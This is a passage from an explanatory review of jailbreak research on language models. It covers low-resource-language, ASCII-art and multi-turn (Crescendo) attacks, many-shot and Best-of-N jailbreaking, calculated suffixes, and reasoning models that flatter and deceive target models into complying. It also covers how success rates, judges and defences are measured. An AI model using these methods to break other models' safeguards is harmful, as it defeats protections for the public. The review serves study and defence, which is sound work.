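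There is less evidence on how well look-alike letters work. Timm and colleagues included them in their tests but didn't publish a separate success rate. The closest comparisons are leetspeak, which had little effect on the models' own refusals in 2023, and misspellings, which were very effective against OpenAI's filters. Look-alike letters probably work like misspellings, getting past simple filters rather than refusal training.

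### Languages with little training data

Translating a harmful request into a low-resource language, one with little text available for training, can disguise it without any encoding. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and translated the replies back into English. The first four languages in the table are low-resource.

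| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |

GPT-4 refused only 5% of the requests in Hmong, but it did not understand most of the rest well enough to help. Sometimes it just identified the language or translated the request. Mistranslation could also spoil the answers it did give. For example, it took the "script" in a request for a hacking script to mean a play.

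The study's best-known figure is a 79% success rate for low-resource languages. The figure counts a request as a success if any of the four languages worked, so the attacker had four attempts. The same method gave 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of training data and 11% for four with a lot, so the gap between the groups is real. It is less fair to compare the 79% with other jailbreaks, such as a popular persona prompt that worked 56% of the time in a single attempt. That was slightly more often than Zulu alone, and the prompt's answers were more detailed.

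Translating a harmful prompt is no longer a very effective jailbreak on its own. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested prompts in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu on seven models from 2024 and 2025. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, with 17% in isiZulu and 13% in Kiswahili. Poor translation is unlikely to explain the low rates, because they kept only the 47 best translations, but this sample is too small to rule out modest differences between languages.

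The same models gave harmful replies much more often in longer conversations, including 53% to 84% of those in English. Since English worked at least as well as the African languages for most models, most of the effect must have come from the longer conversation rather than the language. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages, because the success rate rose when native speakers replaced Google Translate, for example from 69% to 89% in Afrikaans. However, the human testers could also adapt to the model's replies, and their success rate rose by 15 points even in English, which needed no translation.

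### Words as pictures

ArtPrompt, a 2024 attack, uses ASCII art to draw words with keyboard characters. Peng and colleagues report that it achieved high success rates on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama 2, which they attribute to the models' inability to interpret ASCII art. That can't be the full explanation, because a model that couldn't read the picture at all could not have answered the request. More likely, the models could decode the word with some difficulty, but it did not trigger a refusal, and a text filter detected only punctuation.

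If a model accepts images, an attacker can take a more direct route and send a picture of the text. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* describes a 2023 attack by Gong and colleagues that split an instruction into fragments, put them into images and left the model to join them. A filter that reads only typed text misses such a request, and a model that learned to refuse typed requests may not refuse the same words in a picture.

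Timm and colleagues tested text in images in 2026 but again gave no separate success rate. They recommend that developers extract the text from images and pass it through the same filters as other input.

### Does a more capable model help?

Weak models are sometimes safe from encoded prompts because they cannot read them. Morse code and the Caesar cipher were useless for attacking GPT-3.5 Turbo because it produced no usable replies in either. GPT-4 could use both, which made it less safe. Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might likewise be able to follow ROT13 prompts that GPT-4 could not.

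A model that can decode a request can also recognise its purpose. By the time Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4, it refused nearly every Base64 request and gave almost no confused replies. The refusal rate doesn't show whether GPT-4 had learned to understand and refuse these requests or OpenAI had trained it to treat anything in Base64 as suspicious.

Newer models can reason about what a coded message means before they reply. Timm and colleagues say that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more opportunity to notice that something is wrong. They did not compare settings to test this, and their results show that reasoning isn't sufficient. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models with universal jailbreaks, were running at their highest settings. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every combination, even though the first round of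 tests used only medium settings for them.

### What filters can catch

A filter can check whether a message is disguised without working out what it means. *Broken-Token* proposes measuring the average number of characters per token. Ciphers and encodings break into shorter tokens than ordinary text does, so a low average suggests disguise. The check adds almost no computation because the tokeniser has to run anyway. But it would miss a request split between ordinary words, and it would probably flag innocent messages in languages that were rare in the tokeniser's training text.

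Unusual text is often innocent. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents, pairs each type of disguise with a harmless message of similar form. One risky example has random characters inserted into its words, and its harmless counterpart is a customer's question about an order whose number mixes letters and digits. Another harmless message comes from a student practising Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters. A filter that blocked all unusual text would produce many false positives.

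Checking the reply avoids much of this difficulty. If an attacker encodes a question and the model answers in plain English, only the question is hidden. The publisher could block any reply that contains the murderer's name, however the reader asked for it. A classifier that checks the request and reply together can also catch answers that look harmless on their own.

Filtering replies works less well when the reply is disguised too. The Base64 attack worked best when the replies were encoded, the models that Yuan and colleagues tested answered in cipher, and GPT-4 often answered Zulu requests in Zulu. The attacker can decode or translate the answer afterwards, so the filter needs to handle every encoding, cipher and language that the model can write. Timm and colleagues recommend that filters decode common encodings such as Base64 and ROT13, and that they check the conversation history in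 case the harmful content is spread over several replies.

A filter can also miss harmful content in a reply that isn't disguised. OpenAI was already checking replies when Kang and colleagues ran their tests, and the attacks got past those checks as well.

If a model has understood a request in Zulu or Morse code, its activations may show this even when neither the prompt nor the reply contains a recognisable word. Timm and colleagues say that detectors that read activations are therefore often harder to bypass than text filters, though developers still have to calibrate them and check that they work.

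## Attacks that use many turns or many attempts

Most of the attacks described so far try to get a harmful answer with one well-made message. An attacker can also spread the request over a conversation, so that no single message looks harmful, or keep sending versions of it until one succeeds. Some of the earlier results depended on these methods, including those Marx and Dunaiski got from long conversations and those Zeng and colleagues got from repeated attempts at persuasion.

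### Gradual escalation

The best-known multi-turn attack is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024). The attacker opens with a harmless general question about the subject. Each later message refers to something in the model's last reply and asks for slightly more. If the model refuses, the attacker takes back the message and rewords it, so the refusal doesn't stay in the conversation. Microsoft says on its security blog that an attacker can usually reach the goal in fewer than ten exchanges.

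Suppose a reader wants the publisher's chatbot to reveal who committed the murder. The reader asks how detective novels usually hide the culprit, then which of those tricks this author prefers, then which characters the trick would suit. A literature student might ask any of these questions. By the time the reader asks for a scene in which "that character" confesses, the chatbot's earlier replies already contain most of the answer.

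A model predicts what comes next from everything in the conversation, including its own replies. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) compares its attack to the "foot-in-the-door" technique from psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. The researchers also tried to get Meta's Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word, a mild target. They asked first for a history of English swearing, then for a history of the word, and finally for a paragraph using "it".

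| Messages sent | Chance that the model complied with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but with the third naming the word | Under 1% |

The last two rows are the most informative because both requests are for the same paragraph and differ only in whether the user names the word or points to the model's own text. The model's refusals apparently depended much more on how the user phrased the request than on what the answer would contain. However, this was one example on one model, and the researchers measured compliance by whether the reply was likely to start with "Sure" or with "I", as in "I cannot".

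Russinovich and colleagues first carried out the attack by hand on ten tasks and seven models, with at most four attempts at each task. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 cases. In two of those, both on Google's Gemini service, an output filter activated after the model had written the reply. They then had GPT-4 write the attacker's messages and ran this automated version ten times on each of 50 harmful requests. On average, it succeeded in 56% of runs against GPT-4 and 83% against Gemini Pro.

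A filter that checks one message at a time has little to detect, since each message is harmless. Microsoft found that giving its existing filters the whole conversation significantly reduced Crescendo's effectiveness, though it published no figures. Yet Russinovich and Salem wrote in July 2025 that they knew of no defences against multi-turn jailbreaks apart from output filters. They may have meant defences from the research literature. They had tested two of these, which add ethical reminders to each prompt, and Crescendo still often worked.

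Defences built for single messages can also fail against multi-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined a Llama model with "circuit breakers", a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The training had worked well against single-message attacks, but Crescendo got past it. Researchers still use Crescendo as a test attack, for example in *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of how attacks develop over a conversation. But the success rates above were measured on models from 2023 and 2024.

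### Many-shot jailbreaking

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a long, fake dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, adds the question they actually want answered at the end, and sends it all as a single prompt. The prompt is fixed in advance, unlike in Crescendo, where each message depends on the model's last reply.

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. A model that reads thirty English words, each followed by a French translation, will translate the thirty-first. In the same way, a model learns from the examples in a many-shot prompt to comply with harmful requests.

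This became practical when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the typical window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly the length of a long essay. Little more than a year later, some models could take in a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels. The longest attack prompts in Anthropic's research were nearly 70,000 tokens, too long for the typical window of early 2023.

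In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 but that 256 worked consistently. They also gave five models a questionnaire about malign personality traits such as psychopathy, and about 128 examples were enough to make all five give the undesirable answers. The examples did not have to be on the same subject as the final question, as long as they were varied. Examples about discrimination alone did not make the model help with deception, but examples from many other kinds of harm did.

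The effect of adding examples follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer after reading n examples, and E is the average over many requests. The left-hand side is large when the harmful answer is very unlikely and falls towards zero as it becomes certain. C sets how resistant the model is at the start, α sets how fast the examples reduce that resistance, and K is the value that the left-hand side cannot fall below, however many examples are added.

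For example, with the invented values C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the left-hand side halves each time the attacker quadruples the number of examples.

| Examples | −log P | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

A developer who tried only a few examples would see almost only refusals, even though the model's resistance was already falling. The real measurements are harder to convert into success rates because Anil and colleagues tracked the probability of particular written answers, and a model can be very likely to comply but unlikely to use exactly those words.

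The formula also helps explain why refusal training did not solve the problem. Training raised C but hardly changed α. In the invented example, doubling C to 16 means the attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 61%, so the attack requires a longer prompt but still works. Anil and colleagues got the same result when they trained models specifically to resist many-shot prompts. They also found that learning from harmless examples follows the same kind of law, so the weakness may be hard to remove without damaging a useful ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so attacks on them needed fewer.

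Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked much better. In one test with 205 examples, adding warnings before and after the user's text cut the success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals instead cut it only to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured how the warnings affected ordinary use.

Later in 2024, Hughes, Price and colleagues tried a prompt with 100 examples on the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*). By itself, the prompt worked on only 6.3% of their 159 harmful requests. Their requests differed from Anthropic's, so this doesn't measure the improvement exactly, but many-shot prompts had clearly become much less reliable against Anthropic's models.

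### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A weak attack can still succeed if the attacker repeats it often enough. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 100 attempts, about 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000. By the same calculation, Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, a 1.4% chance of success per attempt, implies about a 51% chance of at least one success after 50 attempts.

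But that last number is probably wrong, because the formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that the tries don't affect each other. Suppose an attack on 100 different requests has an average success rate of 1% per try. If every request has a 1% chance on each try, about 63 of them will succeed within 100 tries each. If one request works every time and the other 99 never do, only one will succeed, however many tries the attacker makes. When requests differ in difficulty, putting the average into the formula always overestimates the share that will eventually succeed.

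The Crescendo study shows how large the error can be. Russinovich and colleagues ran several attacks on GPT-4, ten times for each of the 50 requests. One was PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works.

| Attack | Average success per run | Share cracked in ten runs, if independent | Share actually cracked in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56% | Over 99.9% | 98% |
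| PAIR | 40% | 99% | 76% |
| Many-shot | 37% | 99% | 86% |

PAIR never worked on 12 of the 50 requests, though ten independent runs at its average rate would have missed fewer than one. It also did better than the many-shot attack in a typical run and worse over ten runs, so the ranking of the two depends on how many attempts one counts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two attacks. (The many-shot result in the table is probably too low, because Anthropic had not released its examples and the Microsoft researchers had to use substitutes.)

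Tries are also not always independent. A model that picks its words with little randomness will usually give the same refusal to the same prompt, so extra tries add little. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts. On a hosted service, the vendor may notice hundreds of suspicious requests and close the account, which reduces p to zero.

### Best-of-N

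Best-of-N jailbreaking relies on repetition. A program makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, sends the result to the model, and tries again with new changes until it gets a harmful answer or has made N attempts. The program doesn't use failed attempts to choose later changes, and it needs nothing from the model except its replies.

With up to 10,000 attempts per request, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 89% of the 159 requests to GPT-4o, 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% of those to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once, without changes, had worked for only one of the requests to Claude and none of those to Gemini. A hundred attempts per request were enough for 41% of the requests to Claude and 50% of those to GPT-4o. The GPT-4o attempts cost $9 in total. The method also worked on pictures of text, with changes to fonts and colours, and on speech,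 with changes to speed and pitch.

With 500 attempts per request, altered prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as unaltered prompts, depending on the model. The researchers found no pattern in which changes worked for which requests. A prompt that had succeeded once usually failed when they sent it again. It worked on 46% of later tries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They conclude that the method exploits randomness in the system rather than discovering reliable jailbreaks. Even so, 15% is much higher than the success rate of a typical attempt, so some altered versions must have been better than others.

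The success rate grew with N along a curve that Hughes and colleagues described as another power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate, here the share of requests for which an attack succeeds within N attempts. A curve through the two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, has a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) by a little under half. The curve gives a success rate of about 62% after 1,000 attempts and, if the trend continued, 88% after 100,000. With p at 0.6%, the independence formula gives 45% at 100 attempts, close to the real result, but more than 99% at 1,000, far above the curve's 62%.

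The curve lets a developer estimate the success rate of a long attack from a short one. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They also suggested that Best-of-N might eventually get a model to comply with any request.

Two papers give reasons to doubt that. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law, and notes that averaging over requests with unequal chances of success is a well-known way to get curves of this shape. Hughes and colleagues' data support unequal chances, since the requests that took the most attempts on one model tended to take the most on others. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which combined Best-of-N with other techniques, found that some requests worked on nearly every attempt while many failed in all 100 attempts.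 The best description of its data included a group of requests with no chance of success.

If such a group exists, the curve must flatten below 100%, however long the attacker continues. But 100 failures can't prove that success is impossible, because a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 100 times in a row more than a third of the time. The power law is therefore reasonable for predicting attacks somewhat longer than those already tested, but it is weak evidence about what unlimited attempts would achieve.

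More attempts also mean more mistakes by whoever judges the replies. If a judge wrongly counts one refusal in a thousand as a success, after 1,000 attempts it will have recorded a false jailbreak for about 63% of the requests, by the same formula as before. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every reply that their automatic judge had marked as harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that repeating unchanged requests appeared to work 100% of the time when the researchers only looked for phrases of refusal, 50% when a language model assessed the answers, and 42% when the researchers informally read the answers themselves.

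### Calculated suffixes

An attacker who has a model's weights doesn't need to rely on chance. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published a method that adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. A program searches for the suffix s that maximises:

P(compliant answer | request + s)

The program can calculate this probability directly from the weights. It can also calculate the gradient, which estimates how changing each token would raise or lower the probability, so it can try promising changes instead of every possible string. Like the agreeable opening in the Berkeley tests, the suffix it finds makes the model more likely to start by agreeing, but the suffix doesn't have to mean anything to a person.

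Calculated suffixes are usually gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. Perplexity filters, which measure how improbable text is, can flag them without analysing the request's meaning. A suffix's effect can also depend on its position in the prompt. When Anil and colleagues added one to their many-shot prompts, it greatly increased the probability of a harmful answer when the prompt contained no examples, but had much less effect in longer prompts. They suspect the suffix worked only in a particular position.

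### Language models as attackers

An attacker can't calculate suffixes on a hosted model that returns only text, but can use a second language model to search for prompts that work. In PAIR, which Patrick Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, an attacker model starts with a harmful goal and writes a prompt. It then receives the target's reply, with a score for how close the reply came to the goal, and revises the prompt. PAIR is designed to succeed in about twenty queries, far fewer than Best-of-N needs. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), also from 2023, develops several lines of attack at once and drops the least promising. Both methods produce readable prompts, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to catch them.

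In PAIR, the target sees each new prompt without the earlier ones, but in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026, *Nature Communications*), the attacker holds a full conversation with the target. The four attackers were reasoning models, which write out a plan that the target can't see. Each attacker received one set of instructions and one of 70 harmful goals, then had ten turns with each of nine target models, with no human help. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, and only a 5, for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak. Two of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, so they scored some of their own replies. However, the researchers' own scores for a sample of 100 replies agreed closely with the judges' average.

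The study's headline success rate of 97% is the share of goals (68 of 70) that got the top score of 5 at least once across the 36 pairings of attacker and target, not the chance that an attack will work. Even in cybercrime, the most successful category, only 8% of individual replies scored a 5. The results for each model are more useful. They show the share of goals that each attacker achieved against at least one target, and the share that at least one attacker achieved against each target.

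| Attacker | Goals achieved | Target | Goals given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | o4-mini | 34% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet was the most resistant target, giving a top-scoring answer to two of the 70 goals (about 3%). Llama 3.1 70B was the next most resistant, at 33%.

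Two control experiments support the claim that the conversations caused the jailbreaks. When the researchers put the 70 requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring answers to only three. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on ten of the goals, only four of 900 replies got the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues take this as evidence that an attacker needs reasoning ability. The evidence is fairly weak, because they tested only one non-reasoning attacker, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

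Reasoning ability alone did not make a model an effective attacker. Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model, but it often told the target what it was planning, and it sometimes became confused and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to stop once they had succeeded, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes cited ethical concerns when it stopped. Grok 3 Mini, by contrast, kept asking for more detail.

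The attackers were also less autonomous than the title suggests. Their instructions included advice on handling refusals and a list of persuasive strategies, and they mostly used strategies from that list. Flattery and attempts to build rapport appeared in 85% of their messages, and claims of an educational or research purpose in 69%. When the instructions contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attackers did not appear able to succeed. The study shows that a model can carry out the attack once a person has supplied good instructions. Attacks still take much less human work this way, since the same instructions can be reused for any number of goals.

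Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at breaking the safeguards of other models. Their results with the attacking models suggest such a risk, but results ranged from 3% to 90% across the target models, which shows that developers could already defend against these conversations in 2025. The target models ran without an extra filter on their replies. The researchers suggest adding one, though they expect it to be slow and expensive.

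Automated attacks can still beat strong filters. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues described one such attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. They believe it is the first fully automated attack to find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, and the first to beat GPT-5's input classifier without human-written starting material. The attack set off so many flags that they recommend monitoring for patterns across many exchanges.

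## How success is measured and how it has changed across model generations

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which a judge decides it worked. The judge can be a person or another model. The same attack on the same model can have a high or low ASR, depending on how researchers count.

| What changes | Model and attack | One count | Another count |
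|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Claude Fable 5, tree search (TAP) | 5.0% of all attempts | 9.7% of attempts that got a reply |
| Judge | Claude Opus 4.8, PAIR | 7.7% when four of five judges agree | About 49% by the attack's own scorer |
| Number of tries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Best-of-N | 41% of requests within 100 tries | 78% of requests within 10,000 tries |

The last row is from Hughes and colleagues' Best-of-N tests. The other two rows use results from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), for which the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models.

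Fable 5 returned an empty reply to nearly half of the tree-search attempts. An empty reply can't be harmful, so leaving those attempts out almost doubles the attack success rate (ASR). The rate that includes them is more relevant to a company choosing a model, because an empty reply doesn't help an attacker. The rate that excludes them is more useful for studying how well the model resists once it has started to answer.

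The definition of an attempt also varies. In Best-of-N, each prompt is one attempt, whereas in Franco's PAIR tests, one attempt was a whole search that could involve dozens of prompts. Franco also tried six fixed disguises, including encodings and role play, on each of 7,826 requests. The 80 successes against Opus 4.8 were 0.17% of these attempts, or about 1% of the requests if each success was for a different request.

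The choice of requests also affects the ASR. A question that a model would answer anyway raises the ASR without any jailbreak, as many of the legal and lobbying questions did in the 2023 study of DAN prompts. Timm and colleagues tried to avoid this in FAR.AI's 2026 tests. Half of their 360 requests asked for technical information with little or no legitimate use, so that rewording couldn't make them harmless. Their example of a request that rewording can make harmless is asking how to get a gun to shoot a crowd, which becomes an ordinary question without the stated purpose. The experts who reviewed the requests disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, but even in those areas, the models refused almost every request when the researchers asked plainly.

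### Judges and their mistakes

In Franco's tests, the model that scores replies for PAIR counted about half of the attempts on Opus 4.8 as successes. Franco then showed those replies to five judge models from five companies and counted a reply as a jailbreak only if at least four agreed. Only 15.5% of the scorer's successes met this standard, which lowered the success rate to 7.7% of all attempts. The true rate may be higher, because the attack stopped as soon as the scorer reported a success, so some searches ended early with a harmless reply.

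The five judges also disagreed. GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% of all the replies reviewed as harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash classified only 20.0% that way. A study that used only GPT-6 Astra Pro as its judge could have reported more than three times as many jailbreaks as one that used only Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Some replies are hard to judge because the model both refuses and complies. Suppose a reader asks the publisher's chatbot who committed the murder. The chatbot says it can't reveal the ending, but suggests thinking about who had the only key to the greenhouse. Anyone who has started the novel knows the gardener had it. A judge who read only the first sentence of the reply would record a refusal. Franco read a sample of replies that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational framing, and most of these went on to supply what the attacker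 wanted.

Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, score each reply for compliance, for relevance, and for how many of the expected harmful details it contained. A reply had to pass all three tests to count as a success. To check the scores, members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 replies by hand. The model had wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

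The effect of such errors depends on the true success rate:

measured ASR = T × (1 − m) + (1 − T) × f

T is the true success rate, m is the share of real successes that the judge misses, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. FAR.AI's error rates give these results:

| True success rate | Measured ASR |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 76% |

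A judge like this makes very secure models look slightly less secure than they are and insecure models look much more secure. Its errors can lower FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks, which must work on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. With average judging errors, a jailbreak that worked every time would barely qualify. In biology, where the judge missed 33% of real successes, the same jailbreak would score about 67% and not qualify.

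Judges probably miss successful jailbreaks more often when the answer is brief, since a long, detailed answer is easier to recognise. FAR.AI found some universal jailbreaks in biology on an earlier Grok model, but Timm and colleagues acknowledge that its counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Empty successes and the jailbreak tax

A model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer. Asked for the murderer's name, the publisher's chatbot might agree to reveal it but name no one. A judge that only checks for refusals would count this as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly and colleagues proposed also scoring answers on how specific and convincing they are. The evolved persona that stopped nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals scored very low by that standard.

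A detailed answer to a jailbreak prompt can still be wrong. A model that has to decode a cipher or follow pages of strange instructions may answer the question less accurately. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) called this drop in performance the "jailbreak tax". A large drop would act as a last safeguard, since attackers who got past the refusals would get worse help.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested whether the tax still applies to newer models. The researchers work at Anthropic and tested five Claude models. They used multiple-choice tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology, because the answers are known. They put each question through 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best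 result, as a determined attacker would. They then calculated the loss:

loss = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without jailbreak

Losses are measured relative to a model's starting accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost 33.1% on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at its maximum reasoning setting.

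Much of the difference came from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three models and found that accuracy was closely related to how well a model had decoded the question. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, much as GPT-4 had read ciphers better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Most of the jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy very little in every model except Haiku.

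A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards without making its answers much worse. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute, got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. Some elaborate ciphers also got past the classifiers more than half the time, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third.

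Jailbreaks still reduce models' performance. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals carried out a longer task as an agent, and some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. A serious misuse project may be more like that task than like an exam. Multiple-choice tests also understate the loss, because a model can get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing alone.

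Timm and colleagues cite this study to claim that the tax disappears as models improve, which overstates its results. But the results do support Zhu and colleagues' recommendation that developers should not rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

### The same thirty attacks on ten models

Success rates from separate papers are a poor guide to whether models have become safer, because the requests, judges and attack code all differ. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks in a single framework and ran them all on ten models, with requests from the same dataset and GPT-4o as the judge.

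To rebuild each attack, one AI agent planned the code from the paper, another wrote it, and a third checked it against the plan. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Some were higher and others lower, so the differences nearly cancelled out, averaging 0.26 points when their direction was counted.

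For five of the attacks, the agents achieved an average ASR of 66.5% when they had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the researchers' original code. A low ASR can therefore reflect a poor implementation of the attack rather than a secure model.

On the common test, the average attack success rate (ASR) was high for the older OpenAI models, at 78.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.5% for GPT-4o. Each of the 30 attacks worked at least half the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, averaged 29.5%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most resistant, at 9.13%.

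An attacker can choose the most effective attack rather than an average one. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, but another worked 94% of the time. Half of the attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, but one worked 82% of the time. Testing either model with only a few attacks could have made it look almost perfectly safe or almost defenceless, depending on which ones were used.

The two models also had different weaknesses. Attacks that put the request into a structured format, such as code, succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that commercial assistants have to handle such formats well for ordinary customers, which gives attackers more opportunities. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

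The fall from 78.8% to 29.5% probably overstates how much safer the models became. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work on the models available to them. Of the 30 published results that Fang and colleagues reproduced, 28 were for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 came out after most of these attacks, so OpenAI had a chance to train against them, while their creators had no chance to adapt them to the new model. A fairer comparison would also give attackers time to develop methods for each new model.

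### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

In its July 2026 tests, FAR.AI covered newer models and examined how much an attacker would have to spend. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 attacks at random from their list of known techniques, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 from combinations that tend to work. The researchers tried an attack on all 72 requests in the domain only if it had succeeded on at least half of a small set of requests and then on at least half of a larger set. The table gives the number of attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

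| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert's attacks (of 500) | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure comes from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The costs are for an attacker who already has its tools and searches at random. They are useful for comparing models, but someone without the tools would spend more, and an expert could spend much less. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, and the expert's attacks were also more likely to work in several domains at once. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity alone would cost about $24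 by random search, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure is a minimum, because the researchers found nothing whose cost they could measure. Suppose 0.3% of all possible attacks were universal jailbreaks. A random sample of 1,000 would still miss every one of them about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

The random search can't rule out that 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations, or about 300,000, are universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make this less likely, since the expert's method found far more jailbreaks on the weaker models.

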